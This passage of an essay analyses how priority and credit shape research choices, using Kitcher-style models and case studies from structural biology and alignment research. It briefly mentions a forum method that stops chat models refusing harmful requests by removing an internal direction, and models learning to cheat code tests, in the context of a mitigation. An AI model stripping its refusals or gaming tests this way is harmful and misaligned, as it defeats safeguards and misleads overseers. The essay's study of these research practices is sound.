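Other researchers eventually repair much of the damage from rushing. Hill and Stein estimate that later structures of the same proteins closed about three quarters of the gap in quality. But the first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and researchers usually had to grow new crystals and start again. Assuming a structure costs about $120,000, they estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since the archive opened in 1971. The higher figure probably overstates the cost of racing, because it counts every repeated structure, and some would have been worth repeating anyway.

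In experimental fields, researchers racing to be first can save time by collecting less data. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021) simulates a population of scientists in which successful research habits spread. When the simulation rewarded priority, the scientists came to use smaller samples, which made their findings less reliable. Raising the cost of setting up a study reduced the problem, presumably because it made a string of small studies less attractive. Giving more credit to scientists who finished second also reduced it.

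Some journals already protect runners-up in this way. *PLOS Biology*, for example, will consider a paper that confirms or extends a recently published result. The simulation suggests that this should make research more reliable, and so does the structural biology evidence, since scientists rush less when they have less to lose. But this protection also raises s, the runners-up's share of the winner's credit, which draws people back to the most popular approach in the example of 20 researchers. A field may therefore have to choose between more careful work and a wider spread of researchers, unless it has another way to keep people on neglected approaches.

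Romero argues that rewarding whoever is first also discourages people from checking results. Strevens's assumption that a second discovery adds almost nothing holds only if the first finding is right. Reviewers look for mistakes in an experiment's methods but don't repeat it, so scientists get credit before anyone knows whether the result can be repeated. When a large project repeated published psychology experiments, only about 39 per cent gave the same result. The biotechnology firm Amgen tried to repeat 53 landmark cancer studies and succeeded with 11 per cent. Other scientists had cited the studies Amgen couldn't repeat about as often as the ones it could.

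Checking someone else's result earns little credit. A successful replication isn't new, and a failed one is hard to publish because it may only be inconclusive. Romero reports that direct replications make up less than 1 per cent of published findings in the social sciences. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that seemed to show that people can sense the future. Three laboratories repeated one of them without success, and the journal that had published Bem rejected their paper because it did not accept direct replications. A replication can earn credit when it overturns a famous claim, and the same journal did publish another failed attempt, which also combined the results of earlier ones.

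This makes herding harder to diagnose. Kitcher assumed that everyone can recognise a right answer. If only 39 per cent of first findings hold up, a second team using the same method may be doing some of the most valuable work in the field. The best split would then have more people on each approach than Kitcher's formula gives, and probably fewer approaches. The priority rule could spread people over many new ideas and leave too few to check which are true.

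### When AI makes results cheap

Replication is largely not a problem for mathematical proofs, especially when a computer can check them. But if AI can easily write a proof, the proof is no longer evidence that its author put in much work or understands it. Credit for the proof then does little to help a university decide whom to hire.

One possible remedy is to limit how many papers each person can submit. For 2027, ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, allows each author at most 20 submissions, or only one if they have never published at a major conference in the area.

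Such limits resemble the higher start-up costs in the simulation by Tiokhin and colleagues, since both give people a reason to produce fewer and better papers. Their effect on crowding is harder to predict. A newcomer who can submit only one paper may avoid popular problems, where someone else could easily publish the answer first, or she may choose one because reviewers will readily see why the answer matters.

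A field also gains more from spreading out when results take less effort to produce. In the example with ceilings of 0.5 and 0.3, a community of three should put everyone on A when k is 0.2. If AI made each person so productive that k rose to 1, one of the three should work on B, and winner-takes-all credit would be enough to get her to do so. Universities could also start testing how well job candidates understand their own results, but this would weaken the incentive to spread out, because a candidate can pass such a test on a result that somebody else published first. She would then lose less by finishing second, and therefore by joining a crowded project.

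## Examining how credit is given in alignment research

Alignment research has no archive like the one that let Hill and Stein measure what runners-up lose in structural biology. Its results appear at conferences, on the preprint server arXiv, on company websites, in forum posts and in documents that only a few colleagues read. How much a researcher gains by being first depends partly on where she shares her results.

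### Where the work appears

The dataset behind *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) included 2,138 posts from the AI Alignment Forum and 707 arXiv papers, along with blogs, reports and transcripts. Forum posts had one or a few authors, while some papers had 60 or more. Researchers used so many media because they wanted to exchange ideas quickly, but the variety made the field hard for newcomers to survey.

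The formal side has grown a lot since then. A language model classified all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to mid-2026 at the three big machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, using their titles and abstracts. It labeled 2,328 of them as AI safety, a somewhat wider category than alignment. The yearly count rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, even without that year's NeurIPS.

A LessWrong post from 2026, *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, describes a database of close to 4,000 papers. Its author began with about 350 papers, collected everything that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's model Claude read the ones that clearly belonged to the field. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which covers both papers and posts, has about 800 links for the year to November 2025, up from about 300 in the 2024 edition and 200 in 2023, though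 the reviewers say they also looked harder.

These counts use different definitions, so they can't show what share of the work appears in each channel. The channels also differ in how well they record who did something first.

| Channel | How it fixes a date | Whom it names | How others cite it | What tends to be missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences and journals | On publication, often months after the work | All authors, in order | Ordinary academic references | Rejected and unsubmitted work |
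| arXiv | To the second, for every version | All authors, in order | Ordinary academic references | Work its authors think unsafe to publish |
| Company web pages | To the day, when the company chooses | All authors, sometimes with the main ones marked | Links and references that databases can miss | Results the company keeps to itself |
| Forum posts | On posting, though authors can edit later | One person or a few, sometimes under pseudonyms | Links and, less reliably, academic references | A discussion of earlier work |
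| Private documents | No public date | Whoever the readers remember | Hardly at all | Nearly everything, to an outsider |

arXiv keeps the best record. It stamped the first version of the paper by Tan and colleagues (2025), *Inoculation Prompting*, at 20:04:22 UTC on 5 October, and it shows the times of three later revisions. Company pages are less exact but still clear. Anthropic's site dates the work of Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), *Towards Monosemanticity*, to 4 October 2023, lists 24 authors and stars five of them as core contributors.

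A clear date doesn't guarantee that citations go to the right place. A former member of the Anthropic team that publishes such web papers commented that their arXiv versions have almost no citations. People presumably cite the web pages, so counting only citations to the arXiv versions would badly underestimate the work's influence.

The name a paper is cited under can change between versions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, a well-known interpretability paper, lists Hoagy Cunningham first on arXiv, so readers there cite it as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023). The ICLR conference record lists Robert Huben first and gives the citation as Huben and colleagues (2024).

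Forum posts can enter the academic record too. Researchers often use the logit lens to see what a language model would predict partway through its computation, and academic papers credit it to a forum post by the pseudonymous "nostalgebraist". This person gets the citations, but it is less clear how a university would weigh them.

Much alignment research has stayed out of public view. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report in *Mechanistic?* that until mid-2023, people shared most of this work on blogs and forums, in Discord and Slack groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Some members of the alignment community argued against publishing it at all because it might help people build dangerous systems, while others wanted more contact with academics.

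The 2025 shallow review uses only public information. According to its *Methodology* page, it mostly leaves out Discord discussions and privately circulated documents. The review also lists organisations that were active that year but published no technical safety work that the reviewers knew of. One critic complained that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, had kept so much secret that outsiders couldn't learn which approaches it had tried or why they failed. A researcher who can't find out that an idea has failed may spend a year on it, and whoever tried it first gets no credit for finding that it failed.

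### Signs that credit is diffuse

Researchers can be first and still miss the credit, as happened in mechanistic interpretability. An older academic community had been studying the insides of language models since about 2016. When mechanistic interpretability researchers began to publish at conferences, some of these academics complained that the newcomers were reinventing their tools and ignoring about five years of earlier work. For example, Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that a popular guide to mechanistic interpretability credited a technique called activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

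Much of this seems to have been ignorance on both sides. The academics mostly weren't on the forums, and many didn't know the other community existed. But a priority rule can only work among people who read each other's work. If two communities don't, each can credit its own discoverer for the same idea, and a researcher loses very little by being second.

A commenter on LessWrong thought that the forum's rewards made this worse. The commenter argued that academic reviewers reject a paper that reinvents a known idea, even if the new version is slightly more elegant, so researchers have to build on each other's work. On the forum, inventing one's own version is more fun and earns more karma, the score that readers give by voting. The commenter believed that alignment researchers could have understood agency several years sooner if they had built on the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston.

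That is one person's impression. If readers do reward reinvention, the second person to discover something loses little, so researchers have less reason to avoid a problem that someone else is working on. But people who each insist on their own framework are hardly crowding onto one idea. They might spread out too much, or they might do the same work under different names, which would make the research look more varied than it is.

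Researchers can also benefit just by joining an existing approach. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that "mechanistic" has come to describe who wrote a paper more than what method it used, and that many academics adopted the word to show that they were part of the conversation. Their explanation is partly a joke, but they also point out that charities have given millions of dollars in grants for this kind of work. To get one of those grants, a researcher needs to be doing mechanistic interpretability, but she doesn't need to have been first.

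Another forum contributor made this complaint more harshly, writing that people could get a lot of social credit for "working on" alignment by doing things that looked vaguely like a plan for solving it. Others in the discussion doubted that this was easy to fix, and one said he usually couldn't tell whether a technical disagreement came from a desire for credit or from something more innocent, such as natural optimism.

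Long author lists are weaker evidence than they seem. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has nearly 30 authors from well over a dozen organisations, but it surveys what remains to be done, so there was no discovery to take credit for. *Towards Monosemanticity* has 24 authors, and Anthropic starred the five who did most of the work. Potential employers can presumably also find out what the other 19 did.

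### Signs that being first still matters

Most conference papers on AI safety now come from people who seem to have little to do with the alignment community. In 2019, five of the nine papers were linked to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only about 150 of the 954 with available full text were. The count misses some connections, such as a mentor thanked in an appendix, but these can't explain such a large change. The other authors presumably want what machine-learning researchers usually want, including being the first to publish a result.

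The former quantitative trader who wrote the post about the Claude-built database thinks so, and isn't pleased. In this view, most of the papers come from people playing an academic game, in which they publish something novel, get cited, build a reputation and get a good job where they can keep working on fun problems. The writer was new to the field and knows the papers largely through Claude's summaries. Still, a field full of people who want to be cited for something novel meets at least one condition of Kitcher's argument.

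Conference papers don't cover the field evenly, though. The same classification includes 657 papers on interpretability but only 9 on control, the study of how to keep a model from doing harm even if its aims are bad. For now, control researchers have to get most of their recognition outside conferences.

Forums can provide credit. One early contributor wrote on LessWrong that he hadn't cared much about alignment when he started and had mainly wanted attention on the site, and that another well-known contributor had admitted to something similar. He concluded that the field should attract people with ordinary rewards such as feedback, popularity, citations and money. LessWrong also holds an annual review to pick out the older posts that have held up best, so an author can get recognition a year or more after people have stopped voting on a post.

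Someone replied that status within the community was fine but too much money or outside prestige would be risky. It is hard to make serious alignment work prestigious, and easier to stretch the word "alignment" to cover work that is already prestigious. If newcomers did that, the field would grow while the number of people working on the original problem stayed about the same.

Jobs and fellowships also give researchers a reason to want credit for their work. MATS, a fellowship that trains new alignment researchers, contributed to 48 of the conference papers, slightly more than any other organisation on the list. It isn't clear how much of a record someone needs to get started. One forum post complained that people had to study unpaid for a long time before they were good enough to win a grant. A commenter thought this was wildly wrong, and that capable people with no experience could quite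 easily get funding to learn. If the commenter is right, priority matters little for a first grant, but it could still matter a lot for later jobs.

### What happened when people found the same thing

Merton took quarrels over priority as evidence that scientists reward originality. By that test, alignment researchers care who was first, but they don't always act on it.

Sparse autoencoders are the best-known case of near-simultaneous discovery in the field. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates the model's activity into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues, a small team mostly outside the big companies, reported that people could interpret these features. A few weeks later, Anthropic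 published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which used nearly the same technique.

The two teams didn't quarrel, and in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a member of the smaller team welcomed the second paper as a replication and wrote that, as far as they knew, both teams were pleasantly surprised. Both had followed an earlier forum post by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and a contributor called beren, though the writer wasn't sure how directly it had influenced Anthropic. One of the three later estimated that the post had saved Anthropic's line of research between 0.1 and 4 months. This is an unusual way to claim credit, because it is based on how much later the work would have happened without the post, whereas a priority rule gives credit only for having the idea first.

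The second paper was also useful. The two teams looked at different parts of different models, so each result was some evidence that the other wasn't a fluke. Strevens's argument for giving the runner-up no credit assumes that a second success adds almost nothing, but here it added quite a bit.

Saphra and Wiegreffe cite both papers when they introduce the method, but only Anthropic's when they explain what set off a flurry of follow-up work. This suggests that Anthropic's paper got more of the credit. One article is weak evidence, but it matches the pattern Hill and Stein found in structural biology, where being well known mattered more than finishing first.

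A commenter under the comparison post was less optimistic. The commenter thought that many teams were racing to solve the same easy problems and that no single team was critical any more.

In April 2024, a team posted on the forum that it could stop chat models from refusing harmful requests by removing a single direction from their internal activity. The post ended with a section on how to cite it, but it didn't mention an earlier paper on "representation engineering". Two of that paper's authors objected that they had already shown essentially the same thing. One of them wrote that knowingly leaving out such similar work would generally count as plagiarism or citation misconduct, though he added that norms for a blog post are weaker.

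The team replied that it had read the relevant part of the earlier paper carefully. The method described there made models refuse more, whereas the new method made them stop refusing without turning their answers into nonsense. The critics said this was the same experiment with a minus sign, and pointed to a demonstration they had put online with their code. The team hadn't known about the demonstration, which covered one prompt on one model. A third researcher then mentioned her own, still earlier forum post on the subject, but said she considered the new work original anyway.

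The team eventually added a section on related work and removed the section on how to cite the post, but still denied that it had duplicated anything. This seems about right, as the new post tested many more models and prompts but clearly should have mentioned the earlier paper.

The participants also disagreed about how to treat forum posts. The third researcher thought people should be free to post updates without a full review of the literature. One of the critics agreed, as long as they didn't then expect others to cite the post. Otherwise, he said, it would make sense to post research notes every day just to claim priority. Readers voted his comment down heavily, so in this case, at least, they did not reward someone for insisting on priority.

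In October 2025, two groups that had made the same discovery cooperated on publishing it. Both had found that when training examples show a bad habit, such as writing code that cheats its tests, adding an instruction that explicitly asks for the habit makes the model less likely to show it when nobody asks. The groups learned about each other too late to merge their projects, so they agreed on a name and released their papers together. The announcement, *Inoculation prompting*, thanks everyone for caring more about the effect of the work than about "personal accreditation".

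The groups did keep track of who had contributed what. On its research blog, Anthropic credits Tan's group with the name and a third group with concurrent work. The groups may also have given up very little by publishing on the same day, since teams in structural biology that finished within a month of the winner lost no citations. People were also thanked for setting credit aside, which would have been unnecessary if nobody in the field cared about it.

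### When nobody has to share the credit

It matters whether credit is diffuse because Kitcher's lottery depends on dividing the prize, which gives each of the n people working on approach A an expected credit of a(n)/n.

Now suppose that everyone on the approach that succeeds gets full credit, as if the whole group had won. The division by n disappears, and each person on A can expect

a(n)

which is simply A's chance of success and rises as more people join. With m people on approach B, someone on A should switch only when

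b(m + 1) > a(n)

Kitcher's X-ray chemists would follow almost exactly this rule if they knew how many colleagues were working on each method, so undivided credit makes his ruthless egoists choose methods much as those chemists would.

The table again uses the example of 20 researchers, with ceilings of 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. Each figure is one person's chance of working on the approach that succeeds, assuming that A and B cannot both succeed.

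| On A | On B | Each person on A | The same person if she moved to B | Each person on B | The same person if she moved to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.491 | 0.054 | – | – |
| 10 | 10 | 0.432 | 0.267 | 0.259 | 0.445 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.316 | 0.288 | 0.285 | 0.349 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.275 | 0.290 | 0.288 | 0.316 |
| 3 | 17 | 0.226 | 0.292 | 0.290 | 0.275 |
| 0 | 20 | – | – | 0.295 | 0.091 |

The only stable outcomes are everyone on A and everyone on B. If five or more people start on A, the rest join them one by one, and the community ends up with a 0.491 chance of an answer. If three or fewer start on A, they switch to B, and the chance is 0.295. If exactly four start on A, people on both sides would like to switch, and the outcome depends on who moves first. The best split, 11 and 9, would give a 0.695 chance, but everyone on B would move to A.

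Here a community can get stuck on B, the worse approach, just because most people are already on it. A researcher benefits from joining them because their success counts as hers. This didn't happen when a runner-up had to finish the work herself to get credit. The crowd then neither helped nor harmed her, and everybody chose A even when runners-up got full credit.

That could easily happen in a young field if somebody thinks of a better approach after everyone has settled on an older one. The first person to try the new approach has a 0.091 chance of being on the winning side, compared with 0.295 if she stays. Under Kitcher's lottery she would leave at once, because 0.091 is about six times her share of the prize on B.

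Kitcher's remedy for stuck communities is a laboratory head who takes the whole group along. This would work here for a group of five moving from B to A, but the other 15 would then follow and leave B empty. No group of any size could gain by moving from A to B, since B's chance of success never rises above 0.3. So the remedy can replace a bad consensus with a better one, but it can't split the community between A and B.

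This can happen even when credit is partly divided. Suppose each of the 20 people on A got a fixed share of the credit that a lone discoverer would get. One of them would leave for B only if that share were below about 11 per cent. An equal split would give each person 5 per cent, so a field can be a little more generous than that and still give someone a reason to leave. If it gives each member of a successful crowd a fifth of a lone discoverer's credit, everyone will stay on A.

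A researcher may well get as many citations on a crowded approach as on a less crowded one. Suppose every researcher on an approach writes one paper a year and cites ten recent papers by others on the same approach. The average paper then gets ten citations whether 20 or 200 people are working on it, because each newcomer adds as many citations as the average paper receives. Someone working alone on an approach gets no citations from it. Papers still compete for attention, and one that only repeats another should do worse than average. But being in a crowd need not reduce a researcher's citations much if she finds something slightly different to say. This would be true of any field that counts citations, so it is a reason to doubt the safeguard everywhere, not only in alignment research.

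### Which parts of the field fit

The undivided case comes closest to describing people who are paid for working on an approach, such as researchers with grants for mechanistic interpretability. Members of a research team at a large company also get a salary and a place on the author list whether or not a rival team publishes first. The company might lose prestige by coming second, but individual members have less reason to worry about that. Researchers who want the problem solved and don't mind who solves it may behave the same way.

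The fit is poor for a graduate student with a paper under review at ICLR, or for someone who hopes a forum post will lead to a job. They need credit for a particular result, and someone faster or better known can get that credit instead. The argument over refusal is hard to understand if everyone who worked on the subject was going to get full credit anyway.

Some of the field fits neither version, because both give credit only when an approach succeeds. Nobody has solved alignment, so nobody can yet get credit for working on the successful approach. In the meantime, researchers get recognition for partial results and for working on something their colleagues find promising. Partial results can support a modest priority rule, with many small rewards instead of one big one. Recognition for working on a promising approach encourages herding, because it goes to people on the current favourite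 before anyone knows whether it works.

A result that never leaves a company earns no credit outside it, even if it was first, and researchers elsewhere can't tell how many others are working on the same idea. Even a researcher who wanted to avoid a crowded topic might therefore choose one, as the short-sighted agents did in Muldoon and Weisberg's simulations.

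## Testing whether mission motivation can replace credit

Researchers who want the problem solved and don't mind who solves it could cause or prevent herding, depending on what they ask themselves when they choose an approach.

Suppose each researcher joins the approach most likely to work. In the example of 20 researchers, with ceilings of 0.5 for approach A and 0.3 for approach B, all 20 join A, as the X-ray chemists would. The community then has a 0.491 chance of finding an answer.

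She could instead ask how much she would add, given where everyone else is working. With all 20 on A, she would add far more on B, so she moves. Others make the same calculation and follow her until 11 people are on A and 9 are on B. Another move from A to B would then lower A's chance of success by 0.012 and raise B's by only 0.009, so people stop moving. This is the best split, and it gives a 0.695 chance of an answer. Strevens's Marge scheme would reward people for reasoning this way, but a researcher with a mission might do it without the reward.

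Kitcher's altruistically rational scientists choose whatever gives their community the best chance. He considers calling only such scientists rational, which would remove the conflict between individual and community by definition. He prefers to keep the altruism explicit, because traditional accounts of rationality don't require it. Scientists with this aim should agree in advance that somebody may have to work on the worse theory, and each should accept that it may be her.

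Marginal reasoning can also spread researchers across approaches when credit-seeking would keep them all on one. Suppose each approach needs eight people to reach its ceiling and all 20 researchers are on A. Nobody who wants the prize will move to B alone, so the chance of an answer stays at 0.5. A marginal reasoner will move, because A has 12 more people than it needs and her joining B raises B's chance by 0.013 without lowering A's. Others follow, and the chance of an answer rises to 0.8.

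A researcher motivated by the mission can still get stuck on the worse approach if both approaches need a lot of people. Suppose each needs 30, and all 20 researchers are on B, the worse one, with a 0.222 chance of an answer. Moving one person to A would lower that chance, and at least 12 would have to move together to raise it. If everyone had started on A, the chance would have been 0.370.

### Working for truth, for credit or for both

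The philosopher Kevin Zollman used an economic model of scientists' choices to test other philosophers' arguments for credit. *The Credit Economy and the Economic Rationality of Science* (2016), his abstract for a talk, reports that the desire for credit may get scientists to put in more effort but may also misallocate that effort between competing research programmes. In the version he published in 2018, Zollman compared scientists who want only truth, only credit, or both. He judged those with both motives the most rational in many situations, though not all.

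Credit may be bad at spreading researchers out, which would weaken the argument that a field needs it for that purpose. On Zollman's account, the stronger case for credit is that it makes people work.

The example of 20 researchers shows how credit could have both effects. Suppose an answer is worth 1 to each researcher, whoever finds it, and that to work on the problem she has to give up other things worth 0.025. A researcher who wants only the answer will work on the problem if doing so raises the group's chance of finding it by more than 0.025. Otherwise she is better off leaving the problem to the others. A researcher who wants only credit will work on it if her expected share of a prize, also worth 1, is above 0.025.

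| What researchers want | On A | On B | Not working | Chance of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer, from anyone | 7 | 4 | 9 | 0.542 |
| An equal share of the prize | 14 | 6 | 0 | 0.679 |
| Both | 13 | 7 | 0 | 0.689 |

The gap between average and marginal contributions keeps the 14th person on A working when she might otherwise not have worked at all, but it also keeps her on A when she would be more useful on B. If researchers want an answer as well as credit, one person moves to B without anyone working less.

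The order changes if the burden of working falls below about 0.011. All 20 people who want only the answer then go to work, and they settle into a split of 11 and 9, which does better than both of the other groups. Alignment researchers may well be in this position, since they draw salaries, and someone who believes that her own life depends on the answer has a great deal to gain from raising its chance even slightly. The field then wouldn't need credit to make such people work, and in this example credit would divide them slightly worse than they would divide themselves.

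### Choosing what others neglect

Effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, encourages people to reason about the margin deliberately. Its members commonly rate a problem by its scale, its tractability and its neglectedness. In its usual form, the rating is a product of three fractions:

(good done / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / percentage increase in people) × (percentage increase in people / extra person)

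The middle terms cancel, leaving the good done by one extra person. The last fraction is neglectedness. One more person increases a group of ten by 10 per cent and a group of a hundred by 1 per cent. If the first two fractions stay the same, a newcomer does a tenth as much good in the larger group.

Applied to approaches instead of problems, this rule of thumb compares 0.5/n for A with 0.3/(20 − n) for B, and the two are equal with 12.5 people on A. This is exactly Kitcher's rough formula for the prize lottery. A researcher motivated by the prize divides by the number of people on an approach because she would have to share the prize with them, while one motivated by the mission does so because she thinks she is less useful where more people are working. The rule also works very well here, since 12 people on A and 8 on B give a 0.694 chance of an answer, slightly below the best possible.

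The rule works badly when an approach needs a critical mass of researchers. A neglected approach may have few people because a few people can't make progress on it.

The rule can also fail because people stop applying it too soon. Effective altruists mostly use it to choose between whole problems, such as AI risk and malaria. Someone who goes into alignment research because few people work on it may then pick the approach that looks most likely to succeed, without considering how many researchers are already pursuing it.

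Marginal reasoning has not always had much influence on alignment research. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, describes this change in *What just happened?*, a 2026 post about how alignment researchers helped make AI more capable. By his account, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute guided its work in 2015 by asking what it couldn't solve even if the challenge were far simpler. As effective altruist thinking spread through the field, researchers began to justify their choices more directly by the expected consequences.

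### Counting people who are out of sight

A marginal reasoner needs to know who is working on what. Companies and private groups don't announce everything they do, so suppose she sees only half the people on A but everyone on B. She treats A as though it had n/2 people, and she stops moving when

k·p1·e^(−kn/2) = k·p2·e^(−k(N − n))

With k = 0.2, this gives n = 15.0, so about 15 people join A and 5 join B, and the chance of an answer is 0.665 instead of 0.695. If half the people on B were out of sight instead, about 8 would join A and 12 would join B, and the chance would be 0.672. More people therefore join an approach when some of the people working on it are hidden.

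Credit-seekers make the same mistake, because they also think A is less crowded than it is. The table compares the two motives, assuming that credit-seekers share the prize equally and that everyone starts on A.

| Share of people on A that researchers see | On A, marginal reasoning | Chance of an answer | On A, credit | Chance of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11 | 0.695 | 14 | 0.679 |
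| Half | 15 | 0.665 | 18 | 0.585 |
| A quarter | 18 | 0.585 | 20 | 0.491 |

Marginal reasoning does better than credit-seeking in every row. Credit-seekers overcrowd A even when they can see everyone's choices, so they have less room for error. Muldoon and Weisberg's short-sighted simulated scientists were also marginal reasoners, so their result is as much a warning about mission motivation as about credit.

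Kitcher anticipated the objection that scientists don't have this sort of information. He replied that they have an ordinary sense of when a method has too many or too few people, and that putting numbers on it is the same kind of idealization philosophers make when they give theories exact probabilities. The table partly supports him. A marginal reasoner who counts only half the people working on A still gets most of the benefit of dividing the work, but one who counts only a quarter of them loses more than half of it.

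A separate difficulty is that all of these calculations assume people move one at a time, each seeing where the last one went. If 20 researchers on A learn at the same time that nobody is working on B, each can correctly conclude that she would add far more by switching. If they all switch, the chance of an answer falls to 0.295.

One of the principles in Ngo's post would help here, although he proposes it for broader reasons. He advises researchers to assume that they are choosing for many more people than themselves, partly because others copy them and partly because people who think alike will reach the same decision. A researcher who followed this advice would ask what everyone in their position should do, rather than only whether to go to B themselves. They can't all go, but each could go with a probability of 0.45. The 20 choices would then give, on average, a 0.684 chance of an answer.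 That is slightly better than the result of the prize lottery with full information, and researchers wouldn't need to see where others are working.

Real researchers don't choose their careers by drawing lots, and they would have to agree roughly on the ceilings, on k and on the size of the field. But their tastes and talents differ, so following these when options seem about equally good might partly replace drawing lots.

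### Copying somebody else's calculation

Researchers also have to judge how promising each approach is, and they may all make the same mistake. Such a mistake does surprisingly little harm if they reason marginally. Suppose everyone believes B's ceiling is 0.1 when it is really 0.3. Marginal reasoners would put 14 people on A and 6 on B, and the chance of an answer would still be 0.679. Credit-seekers with the same belief would all stay on A, for a chance of 0.491. Marginal reasoners keep some people on B, even if they think poorly of it, because they can see how little another person would add to A.

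This protection disappears if people copy a conclusion without doing the calculation. A commenter under *What just happened?* thinks this happened with research on controlling models that may have bad aims. In the commenter's view, the people who made control popular had reasons that depended on their own position and the state of the field at the time. Many junior researchers took up the topic without knowing those reasons, and some "kinda wasted their time". The commenter partly blames short grants and training programmes in which people have to start building something by the third day, when six weeks of reading first might have served them better.

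This is only one person's opinion, but the mechanism is plausible and particularly bad for marginal reasoning. The claim that hardly anyone is working on B becomes less true with each person who acts on it, whereas the claim that A is a good approach may stay true however many people do. If a respected researcher moves to B because few people work on it, and 15 admirers follow because she did, her reasoning was correct but the result is a herd. The commenter worried that this would happen again when the respected researchers changed topic, because they had put far less effort into explaining their reasons for the new work.

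People with either motive can copy others in this way. A credit-seeker has some reason to hesitate before joining a crowd, since its members will compete with her for recognition, but someone who only wants to help may be reassured by seeing people she admires there.

### Marginal reasoning and self-interest

Ngo thinks that marginal reasoning has already led the field astray. His main complaint is that over the last decade alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did a great deal to make AI more capable while calling the work safety. Though this complaint isn't about herding, his diagnosis applies to any choice of approach. To estimate what she adds, a researcher has to imagine what would have happened without her. She can imagine many scenarios, and if she wants a prestigious job, she can usually find one in which taking it helps.

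His clearest example is the "overhang" argument. An overhang is an unused stock of something AI progress needs, such as computer hardware, that might later allow a sudden jump. Some researchers argued that speeding up progress now would use up the overhang and make later progress slower and safer. Ngo objects that people defended speeding up whichever input they worked on and assumed that some other input would limit progress. As safety researchers found reasons to accelerate one input after another, fewer inputs remained that could slow progress down.

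Such claims are hard to settle even years later. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as alignment research, and OpenAI used it in ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo doubts this, because OpenAI had reported that raters preferred a small model trained with feedback to one over a hundred times larger trained without it. Beth Barnes, another researcher, replied that this comparison was probably misleading because the small model had been trained to please those same raters. All three know the subject well and still disagree about something that has already happened, while a student choosing a topic has to make a similar judgement about the future.

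Ngo also describes how a group can go wrong together. He expects that the people who launched ChatGPT reasoned that someone else would do it if they didn't. He writes that the most likely alternative was other researchers with a stated interest in alignment, who used the same excuse.

The example of 20 researchers suggests that this can happen without any dishonesty. With 11 people on A, each adds 0.012 to its chance of success. Those contributions sum to 0.135, but the group as a whole gives A a 0.445 chance, so the sum leaves out most of what the group achieves. If the group were doing harm, the sum would leave out most of the harm too, and each person could truthfully say that her leaving would hardly change anything.

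Ngo compares such arguments to those of an investor who knows the market is in a bubble but plans to sell just before it bursts. The plan could work, but it depends on what other people with the same plan decide. He wants researchers to choose as if they were choosing for many people, to say publicly which beliefs a decision rests on, and to admit it when those beliefs turn out to be wrong.

The leader of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems on work that is hard to check, replied that it was plausible he was following the same policy as the people Ngo criticised. He agreed that the overhang arguments looked bad or half-baked in retrospect, but he thought Ngo had assumed that alignment research did almost no good. Without an estimate of the benefits, it doesn't follow that the policy failed. He also defended a preference for work with visible results,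 because judging progress by argument alone leaves people open to intellectual fads.

Ngo answered that estimating the benefits would require counterfactuals that he thinks nobody can evaluate reliably. He therefore bases his argument on how people reasoned, not on how things turned out. That is consistent, but it leaves open whether the work was worth doing, and it doesn't show that people with a mission deceive themselves more than others do. Ngo thinks that people working to make AI more capable mainly follow local incentives, and that alignment researchers think about their effect on the world more earnestly than any other community of the same size.

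His own history complicates the contrast between the two motives. He writes that money, prestige and being close to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He wanted credit as well as to do good, and wanting credit influenced his estimate of how much good he would do. If that is typical, adding credit to a mission is more harmful than it looked in the comparison based on Zollman's argument, where each researcher added the two rewards together and neither affected her beliefs about the other.

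### Who pays for a mistake

Credit-seekers have one clear advantage when they misjudge a crowd. The mistake lowers their own chances of the prize, so they can learn from it. When researchers see only half the people on A, 18 credit-seekers end up there and 2 on B. Each person on A believes her chance of the prize is about 0.046, but it is actually 0.027, compared with 0.049 on B. Without counting anybody, she could notice over a number of similar problems that people on B win almost twice as often. If she and her colleagues then moved, the split would shift back towards 14 and 6.

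A marginal reasoner gets no such signal. With 15 people on A and 5 on B, she adds 0.006 to the chance of an answer by working on A and could add 0.020 by moving to B. But if the community fails, she can't tell whether moving would have changed that, and if it succeeds, she has no reason to ask. The team leader from Anthropic points out a related bias, that people looking back at their own record tend to favour action because its effects are easier to observe than those of holding back.

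Credit corrects mistakes only if crowding reduces each person's share of the credit and rewards come often enough for people to learn from them. Both conditions are doubtful in alignment research, so people who seek credit in this field may get little more correction than people motivated by the mission.

People with a mission may also be worse off for being right. A researcher from the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, replying to Ngo, recalled that in early 2023 the group had seen several easy ways to make language models more capable. It chose to work on theory instead, then had trouble keeping people and getting funding, though its funding has since improved. "You get ~zero credit for steps not taken", he wrote. He thinks most people can't keep making such sacrifices for long. In his view, their beliefs gradually shift until the rewarding choice also looks like the right one,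 and being intelligent only helps them find better justifications. He would rather change the incentives than rely on self-denial.

Another commenter disagreed, writing that he could probably earn ten times as much working on AI capabilities but would much rather not die. Ngo partly agreed with both. He accepted that most people may not manage it, but he hoped to build small communities that do give credit for turning down a job or leaving a dangerous idea alone.

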